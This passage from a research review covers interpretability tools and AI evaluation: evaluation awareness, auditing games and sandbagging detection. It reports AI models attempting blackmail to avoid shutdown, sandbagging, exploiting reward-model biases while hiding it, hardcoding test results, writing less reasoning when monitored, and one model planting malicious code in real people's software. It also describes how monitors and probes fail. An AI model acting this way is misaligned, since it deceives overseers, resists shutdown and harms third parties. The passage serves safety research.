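The way the signal develops during training also fits this explanation. Heidari and colleagues found it in the Olmo models before any chat training, when the models had learned only to continue text. Exams and benchmark questions appear in such text, and recognising them helps a model predict what comes next. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, improved the separation and changed the direction. The direction then hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to connect test-like text with their own situation, but a probe alone can't show that.

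When Heidari and colleagues steered the activations of four models towards the evaluation side, three of the models mentioned tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 means explicit awareness, the average score rose by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular. Steering the other way could lower few scores, because at least 93.9 percent of each model's unsteered outputs already scored 0. The steering direction came from prompts about evaluators, so adding it could make a model write about evaluators without making it believe that one was present.

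*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found strong probe signals across 35 open models, typically peaking just before the middle layer. However, steering at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of the three models tested, moving the AUC by at most 0.017. The paper concludes that the signal is spread over many layers and needs a broader intervention. The models may instead represent the difference between tests and real use but seldom act on it, and a failed intervention at one layer can't show which explanation is right.

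### Suspicion in written explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning from emails that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's explanation included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

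Nobody can check this claim against what the model really believed, so the researchers tested the method indirectly. They varied three things that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the explanations changed to match. As with the coding sessions described earlier, they counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the explanations for 50 random tokens. The grader had to distinguish explanations that mentioned a test from those that only described an exam-like format. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97 percent of the time.

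They first compared tests with real use. They ran the NLA on seven alignment evaluations, which look for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and nine capability evaluations. On 10 of these 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The model voiced awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts only on the blackmail test. Among the coding sessions, 2 in 50 (4 percent) counted as aware. Real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful are a harder control, because they resemble safety tests in subject. Rates there were also low, though not zero.

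The second comparison used steering. The researchers subtracted activations on a neutral prompt from activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested, then added the difference at every layer. The explanations mentioned tests more often on all six evaluations tried, and less often when the researchers subtracted the difference. This shows that the NLA can detect an artificially added representation of testing. It is weaker evidence about suspicion that arises naturally, which may take another form.

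The third comparison used user prompts from eleven evaluations, which Claude had rewritten to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of transcripts showing awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise, and some rates were already so low that they could hardly fall.

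Together, these comparisons are better evidence than the probe scores, because the explanations moved in the expected direction under quite different changes. But they don't fully separate suspicion from recognition of a familiar format. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, some explanations named the benchmark. A model may recognise a well-known problem set without concluding anything about its own situation, and realistic rewriting removes both the familiar format and the reason for suspicion.

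The percentages also depend on the number of explanations per transcript. If each of a transcript's 50 explanations independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test, about 5 percent of transcripts would contain at least one mention. With a 1 in 100 chance, about 40 percent would. A rate of 20 percent therefore does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rates only to compare conditions.

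In the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model stated it outright. This is partly because of sampling. If the statement takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token reply, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60 percent of the time. But the explanations showed no awareness even at tokens right next to the statement, so better sampling wouldn't fix the problem. The NLA can evidently miss a suspicion even as the model writes it down, so a low NLA score is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

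### Removing the suspicion

Detecting a suspicion in a model doesn't show that it affects what the model does. *Verbalizable Representations* tested for an effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a similar blackmail scenario where the man with the secret is an executive. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" when it reached the news that it would be shut down.

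To test whether the suspicion made the model less likely to blackmail, Anthropic's researchers collected 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". Each had ranked among the lens's top 20 somewhere in the six versions of the blackmail prompt. They ablated the directions for all 28 at every token, in all the layers where the lens gives meaningful readings. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt with the ablation and 30 without.

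| | Normal model | With the 28 directions ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The normal model typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". The ablated model treated the shutdown as real, and in 13 cases concluded that blackmail was its only option. The normal model never attempted blackmail in 180 responses, so its true rate on these prompts is probably below 2 percent, and the increase is unlikely to be chance. The result still depends on only six versions of one scenario.

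The drop from 71 to 3 percent doesn't establish that the model stopped suspecting the scenario was fake. As described earlier, Nanda objects that the ablation may have removed the words and not the suspicion. The rise in blackmail doesn't fully answer this objection, because the model reasons in writing before it acts. If it can't write that the scenario is fake, it does the rest of its reasoning without that doubt in the text, and it might then act differently even if it still had an unstated suspicion.

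The ablation might also have damaged more than suspicion. "Fake", "sham" and "fals", the start of "false" and "falsify", could help the model judge whether an action is dishonest as well as whether a scenario is real. Ablating 28 unrelated words of similar strength would help test this. The ablated model could still reason about ethics. In the large majority of responses it declined to blackmail, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation.

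The researchers conclude from those refusals that suspicion was only one cause of the model's good behaviour. This seems right whether the ablation removed the suspicion itself or only stopped the model from writing that nothing was at stake, because the model usually refused either way.

Studies of other models disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering test awareness could shift safety-related behaviour in different directions in different models. Knecht and colleagues added and removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most. These studies used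 different interventions, and a persistent internal signal may affect a model more than one inserted sentence does.

### Thinking about the grader

A model can treat its task as real and still tailor its answer to a grader, as in the case of Claude Mythos Preview's hidden macro, described earlier. The transcript came from training, so the model was probably right to expect a grader. The case shows a possible motive, but nobody changed the model's representation of the grader to test whether the variable would disappear.

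Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made that kind of change in the experiment described earlier, where Opus 4.6 gave even numbers for a reward although the user had asked for an odd number. Without the reward formula in the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number. When the formula was included, the model never mentioned the reward, but the explanations suggested that it had noticed the formula, suspected an alignment test, and was considering both odd and even numbers.

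The steering result showed that the model's choice depended on what it represented about the reward. This is more informative than the finding that the model detected the formula, which was in the prompt. The researchers warn that the behaviour is brittle and that small changes to the prompt may remove it.

If the explanations were right that the model suspected a test, its suspicion also did not lead to better behaviour, since it went along with the formula and ignored the user. A model that suspects a test still has to work out what the testers want, and here the formula appeared to show that.

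*Verbalizable Representations* examines a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, share certain biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model was also trained to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on prompts unrelated to either. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training. The words may partly come from training documents about reward-model biases, like the traces of narrow fine-tuning discussed earlier, so they don't establish that the model was thinking about its grader each time.

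### A model that marks its suspicions

None of these studies had labels for whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to create them. It trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add the symbol "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to add the symbol to its own answers and to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. Anyone who knew what the symbol meant could then see which prompts the model had recognised as tests.

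The researchers gave this model's activations to ten probes, 22 versions of a J-lens readout and several versions of an activation oracle. They had built all of these tools on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. The tools received activations from before the symbol appeared, and none could reliably predict whether it would appear.

This result is discouraging, especially since the model relied on fairly obvious clues such as multiple-choice questions. However, the symbol is an imperfect label. When a system prompt identified the model as a member of the invented family, the symbol appeared on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but on only 5.0 percent of harmful requests from the HarmBench test. Telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3 percent. On the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, the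 same statement raised the rate only from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, although the original Qwen had spontaneously suspected an evaluator's intent in 13.5 percent of cases.

In such scenarios, a tool that correctly detected suspicion would get no credit, because the symbol would be missing. The additional training may also have changed how the model represents tests, which would put tools built on the original model at a disadvantage. The experiment, which did not include NLAs, gives good reason to distrust an off-the-shelf detector on a new model, but it doesn't show that the model's activations lack the information.

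### Recent models

Reported awareness has risen in recent Claude models, though the figures measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model made about 30 percent more remarks about tests than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, and said its reasoning about tests had changed little.

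For later models, Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to review each audit transcript and a judge to score it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect the model's awareness of being evaluated to a specific choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

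On its face, this means suspicion influenced Mythos 5.2's behaviour in more than two fifths of the transcripts. But cheema points out that the report gives little idea of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Awareness might make the model refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have carried out, or only make it add a comment to a refusal it would have given anyway. A judge who sees a connection in the readings is also inferring it. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to suppress the signal and see what the model did instead.

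According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some of the decline in monitorability that AISI reported in December 2026 came faster than AISI had expected. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. That is much higher than Anthropic's 43 percent, but the tests were different, and considering a possibility is a lower bar than acting on it.

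Other companies' models also show awareness of observers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The OpenAI result is stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour than Gemini's remark about evaluators, because the agents' behaviour changed with what they were told.

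A model can also be mistaken about its situation, which may make it more dangerous. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations, where Mythos 5 frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated.

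The model's claim that nothing was real may have been an excuse for the attack rather than an honest mistake that caused it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

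Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two candidate explanations, better training and greater awareness of being evaluated. Suppressing the newer models' representations of being tested, then counting their attacks, would help decide between the two, provided this left the models otherwise intact. Outside evaluators can't run that experiment without access to the models' activations, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need it.

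## How does a full investigation run, and do these tools help?

Outside evaluators have good reason to ask for a model's activations only if these reveal things that questioning the model would miss. One of Anthropic's best-documented investigations concerns the case mentioned earlier, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian.

### From a Russian reply to faulty data

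In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined most closely, the user wrote about despair at 3 a.m. while drinking vodka. The user's mother was asleep in the next room.

Changing the vodka to champagne did not stop the Russian reply, and explanations from the researchers' natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA did not just tend to produce mentions of foreign languages in general.

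The model seemed to be looking for faint clues to the user's native language. The researchers eventually found faulty fine-tuning examples in which the prompts were translated but the replies were not. These could have taught the model to look for such clues, because guessing the user's native language would help it predict the reply. Retraining the model without these examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

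Two later results raise doubts about how much the NLA contributed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an AI investigator examined the same transcript with the J-lens and found nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". The champagne test can't show which tool was right, because it doesn't show when the model first represented Russian. The J-lens may have missed an early representation, or the NLA may have reported one that wasn't there.

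*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Opus could do the same for three other cases from the NLA study, including the one where Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of the tool's 492. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced their wording. An NLA reading can also give an investigator a reason to check one guess before others. Still, someone without access to the activations might well have thought to search the same data.

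### A game with a known answer

To measure how much a tool helps, researchers can run an auditing game, in which they hide something in a model and compare investigators who have the tool with those who don't. Marks and colleagues (2025) based one on the model described earlier that exploits supposed biases in reward models. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they recommend seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

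*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. A team can attempt the exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh every time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced an investigator agent that could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools.

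Their agent could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful SAE may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. That would be less useful in a real audit, where such documents may be very rare or may not exist.

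### Winning without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. To win, the investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Noticing that the model put chocolate in every recipe was not enough. The investigator could name the Oxford study, find documents about it, or cite internal readings that connected a habit with reward-model bias.

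Anthropic reports that investigators with NLAs won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data. Investigators without NLAs won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but most investigations still failed. If each run had an independent 12 percent chance of success, ten runs would include at least one win about 72 percent of the time, but someone would still have to work out which reports were right.

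In a typical successful investigation, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA on the reply. Some explanations, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training text did not include the Oxford documents, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so the verbaliser could have supplied the secret from its own weights, as the Qwen oracle did with censored information.

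NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. This is evidence against that explanation, because the choice of layer should matter less if the secret came only from the verbaliser's weights. However, the researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, and an auditor looking for an unknown secret would not have that information.

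The scoring rules may also have favoured NLAs. The researchers thought an earlier automatic grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. The clause makes sense in a test without training data, but it rewards the kind of evidence NLAs provide.

The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for reward-model bias in general. An SAE tends to learn concepts that appear often in its training text, and reward-model bias was probably rare in the generic text used here.

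When investigators could search all the training data, NLAs raised their win rate further. Investigators did even better when they could search only the pretraining text, but NLAs gave no benefit there. The investigator agent seems to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so it mostly searched data from those stages when it could. With only the pretraining text available, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

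NLAs also did not help the investigators find many more odd habits. They usually had to provoke a habit in conversation before the NLA could explain it, so the tool mainly helped them connect known habits to their common cause.

### The J-lens in the same game

As described earlier, the J-lens also hints at this model's secret by showing the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies. They appeared most often when a prompt, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, invited one of the biased habits. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. But Anthropic's researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to notice them among more prominent words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

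*Verbalizable Representations* tested the J-lens as an agent's tool on a different task. Claude Opus 4.6 assessed 18 claims about what another copy of Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts, including the Russian reply. For each claim, a judge awarded up to five points for a correct answer and up to five for the evidence. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the NLA on four of the six transcripts. Compared with an SAE, the J-lens led to modestly better results on four claims and worse results on one.

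The J-lens did much worse than the NLA on the other two transcripts. On the transcript where the model gave an even number for a reward, the J-lens scored 4.5 and the NLA scored 10.0. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered too ambiguous to establish that the model suspected a test. On the Russian reply, the J-lens scored 6.0 and the NLA scored 9.9. The investigator using the J-lens lost points for concluding that nothing Russian was represented before "vodka".

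However, the answer key came from the NLA study, so an investigator could lose points for contradicting an NLA explanation that was itself wrong. The NLA's near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of its accuracy. The researchers also limited the J-lens to a single layer to match the NLA, although J-lens users normally compare several.

### Do the tools beat plain questioning?

An auditor could also ignore the activations and just ask better questions. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of each group.

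Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and in every run it could also chat with the model normally. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or writing the user's messages, with the investigator's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
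| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate rose only from 33.5 to 34.4 percent. The larger gain on document-trained models fits the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning on documents can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. With the stronger training against confession, investigators with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than those with chat alone.

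Some tools helped much more with particular behaviours than they did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Investigators with chat alone discovered this in 1 of 16 runs, while those with an SAE did so in 8 and those with an activation oracle in 14. But prefilling with prompts from a second model worked in 15. No white-box tool helped find another behaviour, which was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When a tool had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

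A tool can produce useful evidence that an agent fails to use. In two thirds of the runs where investigators could use plain text completion, they never tried it. Steering towards honesty often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and investigators wasted time following this up. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is one of the smaller Claude models, and a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

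How much a tool helps also depends on what is hidden. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box methods helped it find racial bias, but steering reduced its recovery of age bias by 0.21. Investigators with chat alone did better on models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79).

### When a model explains itself wrongly

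If a model gives a true explanation of its behaviour when asked, a white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked well enough. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models based on Gemma 2 2B. Each model made yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might break a safety rule only if logging was off. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and the rest to give none.

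An investigator saw ten decisions and, in some versions, the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible accuracy:

gain ≤ √(I / 2),

where I is the information that the tool's output adds about a decision, beyond the examples, the model's explanation and the new case itself. If the tool adds no such information, it can't help. An ideal investigator would never do worse with an extra tool, since it could ignore the output, but the AuditBench results show that real agents sometimes do.

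When a model's self-explanations were correct, asking it questions worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools based on derivatives raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing (which produces attribution graphs) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also ran an automated search for better methods, but its 78 experiments produced only modest further gains.

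They attribute this to most tools showing what the model represents about the input, whether or not it affects the decision. Suppose a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is 3 × risk + 0 × colour. The activations may represent both risk and colour, so both may appear in a readout, but the derivatives are 3 and 0, which identify risk as the deciding factor. The models were small and the rules were simple, so the exact gains may not carry over to larger systems. The investigators also knew all ten possible factors, which made their task easier than a real audit.

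### Behaviour nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues ran a larger test on behaviour that arose naturally. An AI investigator looked for surprising replies, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. In 26 of 30 replies, the model said that the results of randomNum(10, 2) ranged from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently misled it.

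Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcripts and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. In some versions, Opus could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two models tested. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

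The tools influenced the predictions, but misleading or incomplete readings offset the helpful ones. The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first had caused the second. When an edit changed the behaviour, NLA explanations explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted secrets are easier to find because they show up as concepts that don't belong in the conversation. A natural cause is usually already in the prompt, so seeing it in the activations reveals little.

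This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour, especially since several of the researchers had helped develop oracles and NLAs. It is weaker evidence about investigations that combine readings with interventions, because Opus was not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, as those experiments would have revealed the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes making such tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

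### Interfaces and automated investigators

Most of the audit readings in *Verbalizable Representations* came from people inspecting the J-lens by hand. Throughout the study, the researchers used the interactive grid described earlier. Neuronpedia offers the same kind of display for open models and has a page where anyone can run an NLA on text of their choice. Anthropic also released the NLAs, which let Lek and colleagues run their outside tests.

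The user of a viewer still has to decide where to look. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat assistant for people who don't want to write code. The user uploads a model and asks a question in ordinary language. One language model rewrites the question, a router sends it to a suitable tool, and the assistant returns an interactive chart with an explanation. This should make the tools easier to use, but a fluent explanation could hide the fact that a reading is unreliable. A good test would be to give users models with known secrets and see whether they reach better conclusions with the assistant than without it.

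InterpAgent, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system for testing and revising feature labels, automates more of the work. A supervisor passes each request to either an agent that searches for features or one that explains them, and records every hypothesis and test. In one example, a user asked for features related to explosives. The search agent found candidate features by comparing hazardous prompts with similar harmless ones, and the system then tested whether changing a feature affected the model's refusals.

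Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 64 percent of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison favored revised labels, because up to four of them competed with one original. If all five were equally good and their scores were independent, a revised label would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. The chance level is probably lower, since revised labels tend to resemble one another. Even so, a fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision. The system also used the same measures to revise the labels and to score them.

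Anthropic already uses automated investigators in its audits. One agent from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In a later test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent examined five models. The pair identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the three models had not been trained to hide the sabotage, so they were much easier to find than a model that conceals its aims.

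## How do the same readings serve capability assessment and alignment evaluation?

A single reading of a model's activations can be relevant to both capability and alignment evaluations. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can find security flaws in software, while an alignment evaluation examines how it acts when it has a choice. Developers do both because a model that conceals its aims is more dangerous the more it can do.

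In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, J-lens readings from the middle layers showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had noticed a bug in code it was reading. For a capability assessment, this is evidence that the model can spot such a mistake without writing out any analysis. For an alignment evaluation, it is evidence that the model had information its text might leave out. If the model had summarized the code for a user without mentioning the bug, nobody could have told from the transcript whether it had missed the bug or kept quiet about it.

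The two conclusions need different follow-up tests. To support the claim about capability, a researcher could fix the bug and check that the reading disappears, since words like "error" are common around code. The claim about alignment also requires a reason to think the model should have mentioned the bug, because a summary doesn't have to list every flaw.

Tests that forbid written working measure silent ability more directly. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems with written working and 60 without. The model doesn't need written reasoning for those 60, so a monitor that reads only its text could miss all the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. This makes the model more capable but harder to monitor through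 its text. The test score doesn't show whether the model reasoned silently or recalled a familiar problem, but readings of the intermediate steps can help distinguish the two.

### Unable or unwilling?

Developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing its dangerous capabilities. A low score is reassuring only if the model can't do the task, so scores are hard to interpret if the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability.

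In November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model answered a set of multiple-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when they framed the questions as harmful. Steering a single feature reversed most of the drop, so the model could still answer the questions. These results are preliminary, and the model need not have been following a strategy. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and a wrong answer may be the closest option to refusing in a multiple-choice test.

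Psychologists test for faked memory problems by checking whether someone scores worse than chance, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to language models. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 would be about 3.5 standard deviations below that, which suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks C scores about 25 percent, the same as one that knows nothing. The test would also miss a model that aims for a mediocre score well above chance.

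### An auditing game for sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well investigators could detect sandbagging when someone was trying to fool them. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained.

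The sandbagging models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, performed badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points. Because it gave no help with the task, this gain showed that the model already had the ability. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious but did not affect their accuracy.

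In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones. Coin flips would get at most one right about 19 percent of the time, so the game is better evidence of why particular methods failed than of how often they fail.

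Questioning the models and reading their answers failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that lacked the ability. Probes did better, detecting deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks, but they raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, such as using double negatives. The blue team had trouble calibrating the probes and explaining their scores, so it couldn't easily tell which alarms were correct.

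In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single demonstration from the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This helped the blue team catch the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes improved harmless models too. A model whose score rises from 40 to 60 percent after one example may have stopped sandbagging, or may have learned what kind of answer the test requires.

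A developer that only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to settle which explanation is right. It can train the model on a demonstration and use the higher score, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this training for now. The demonstration has to come from the same task, because training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not reliably remove the sandbagging. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals may also resist this training more than one that follows a simple password rule.

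Probes had looked better in AISI's earlier experiments, where researchers told small open models to underperform. In *White box control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor report that the probes performed consistently well, while language models that read the chain of thought got worse at detecting sandbagging as the tasks got harder. The difference between the earlier and later probe results resembles the one between instructed and trained lies discussed above.

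Fine-tuning alone can cause false alarms. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that probes trained to separate sandbagging models from the original model also flagged 99 percent of examples from models with harmless fine-tuning.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and probes trained specifically on sandbagging. Both showed some promise, but by then the researchers knew the answers. Other methods are meant to restore the missing ability without identifying a deceptive state. Tice and colleagues, whom *Below-Chance Blindness* cites, did this by injecting random noise into the model. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that something was suppressing its performance.

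### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is in both capability assessments and alignment evaluations. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities may do worse on purpose, and one that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to heighten evaluation awareness made models strategically underperform more often. Code generation was an exception. Models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly but then produced correct code, so someone reading only the reasoning would have overestimated how much they underperformed.

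The best-known attempt to correct an alignment score for evaluation awareness is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80 of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered it away from directions associated with this suspicion. They derived some of these directions by contrasting prompts that called a scenario fictional with prompts that called it real. With this steering, the model mentioned tests less often. It misbehaved in 0 to 5 percent of cases under most settings, and in up to 8 or 9 percent with some directions. Random directions neither reduced mentions of tests nor increased misbehavior.

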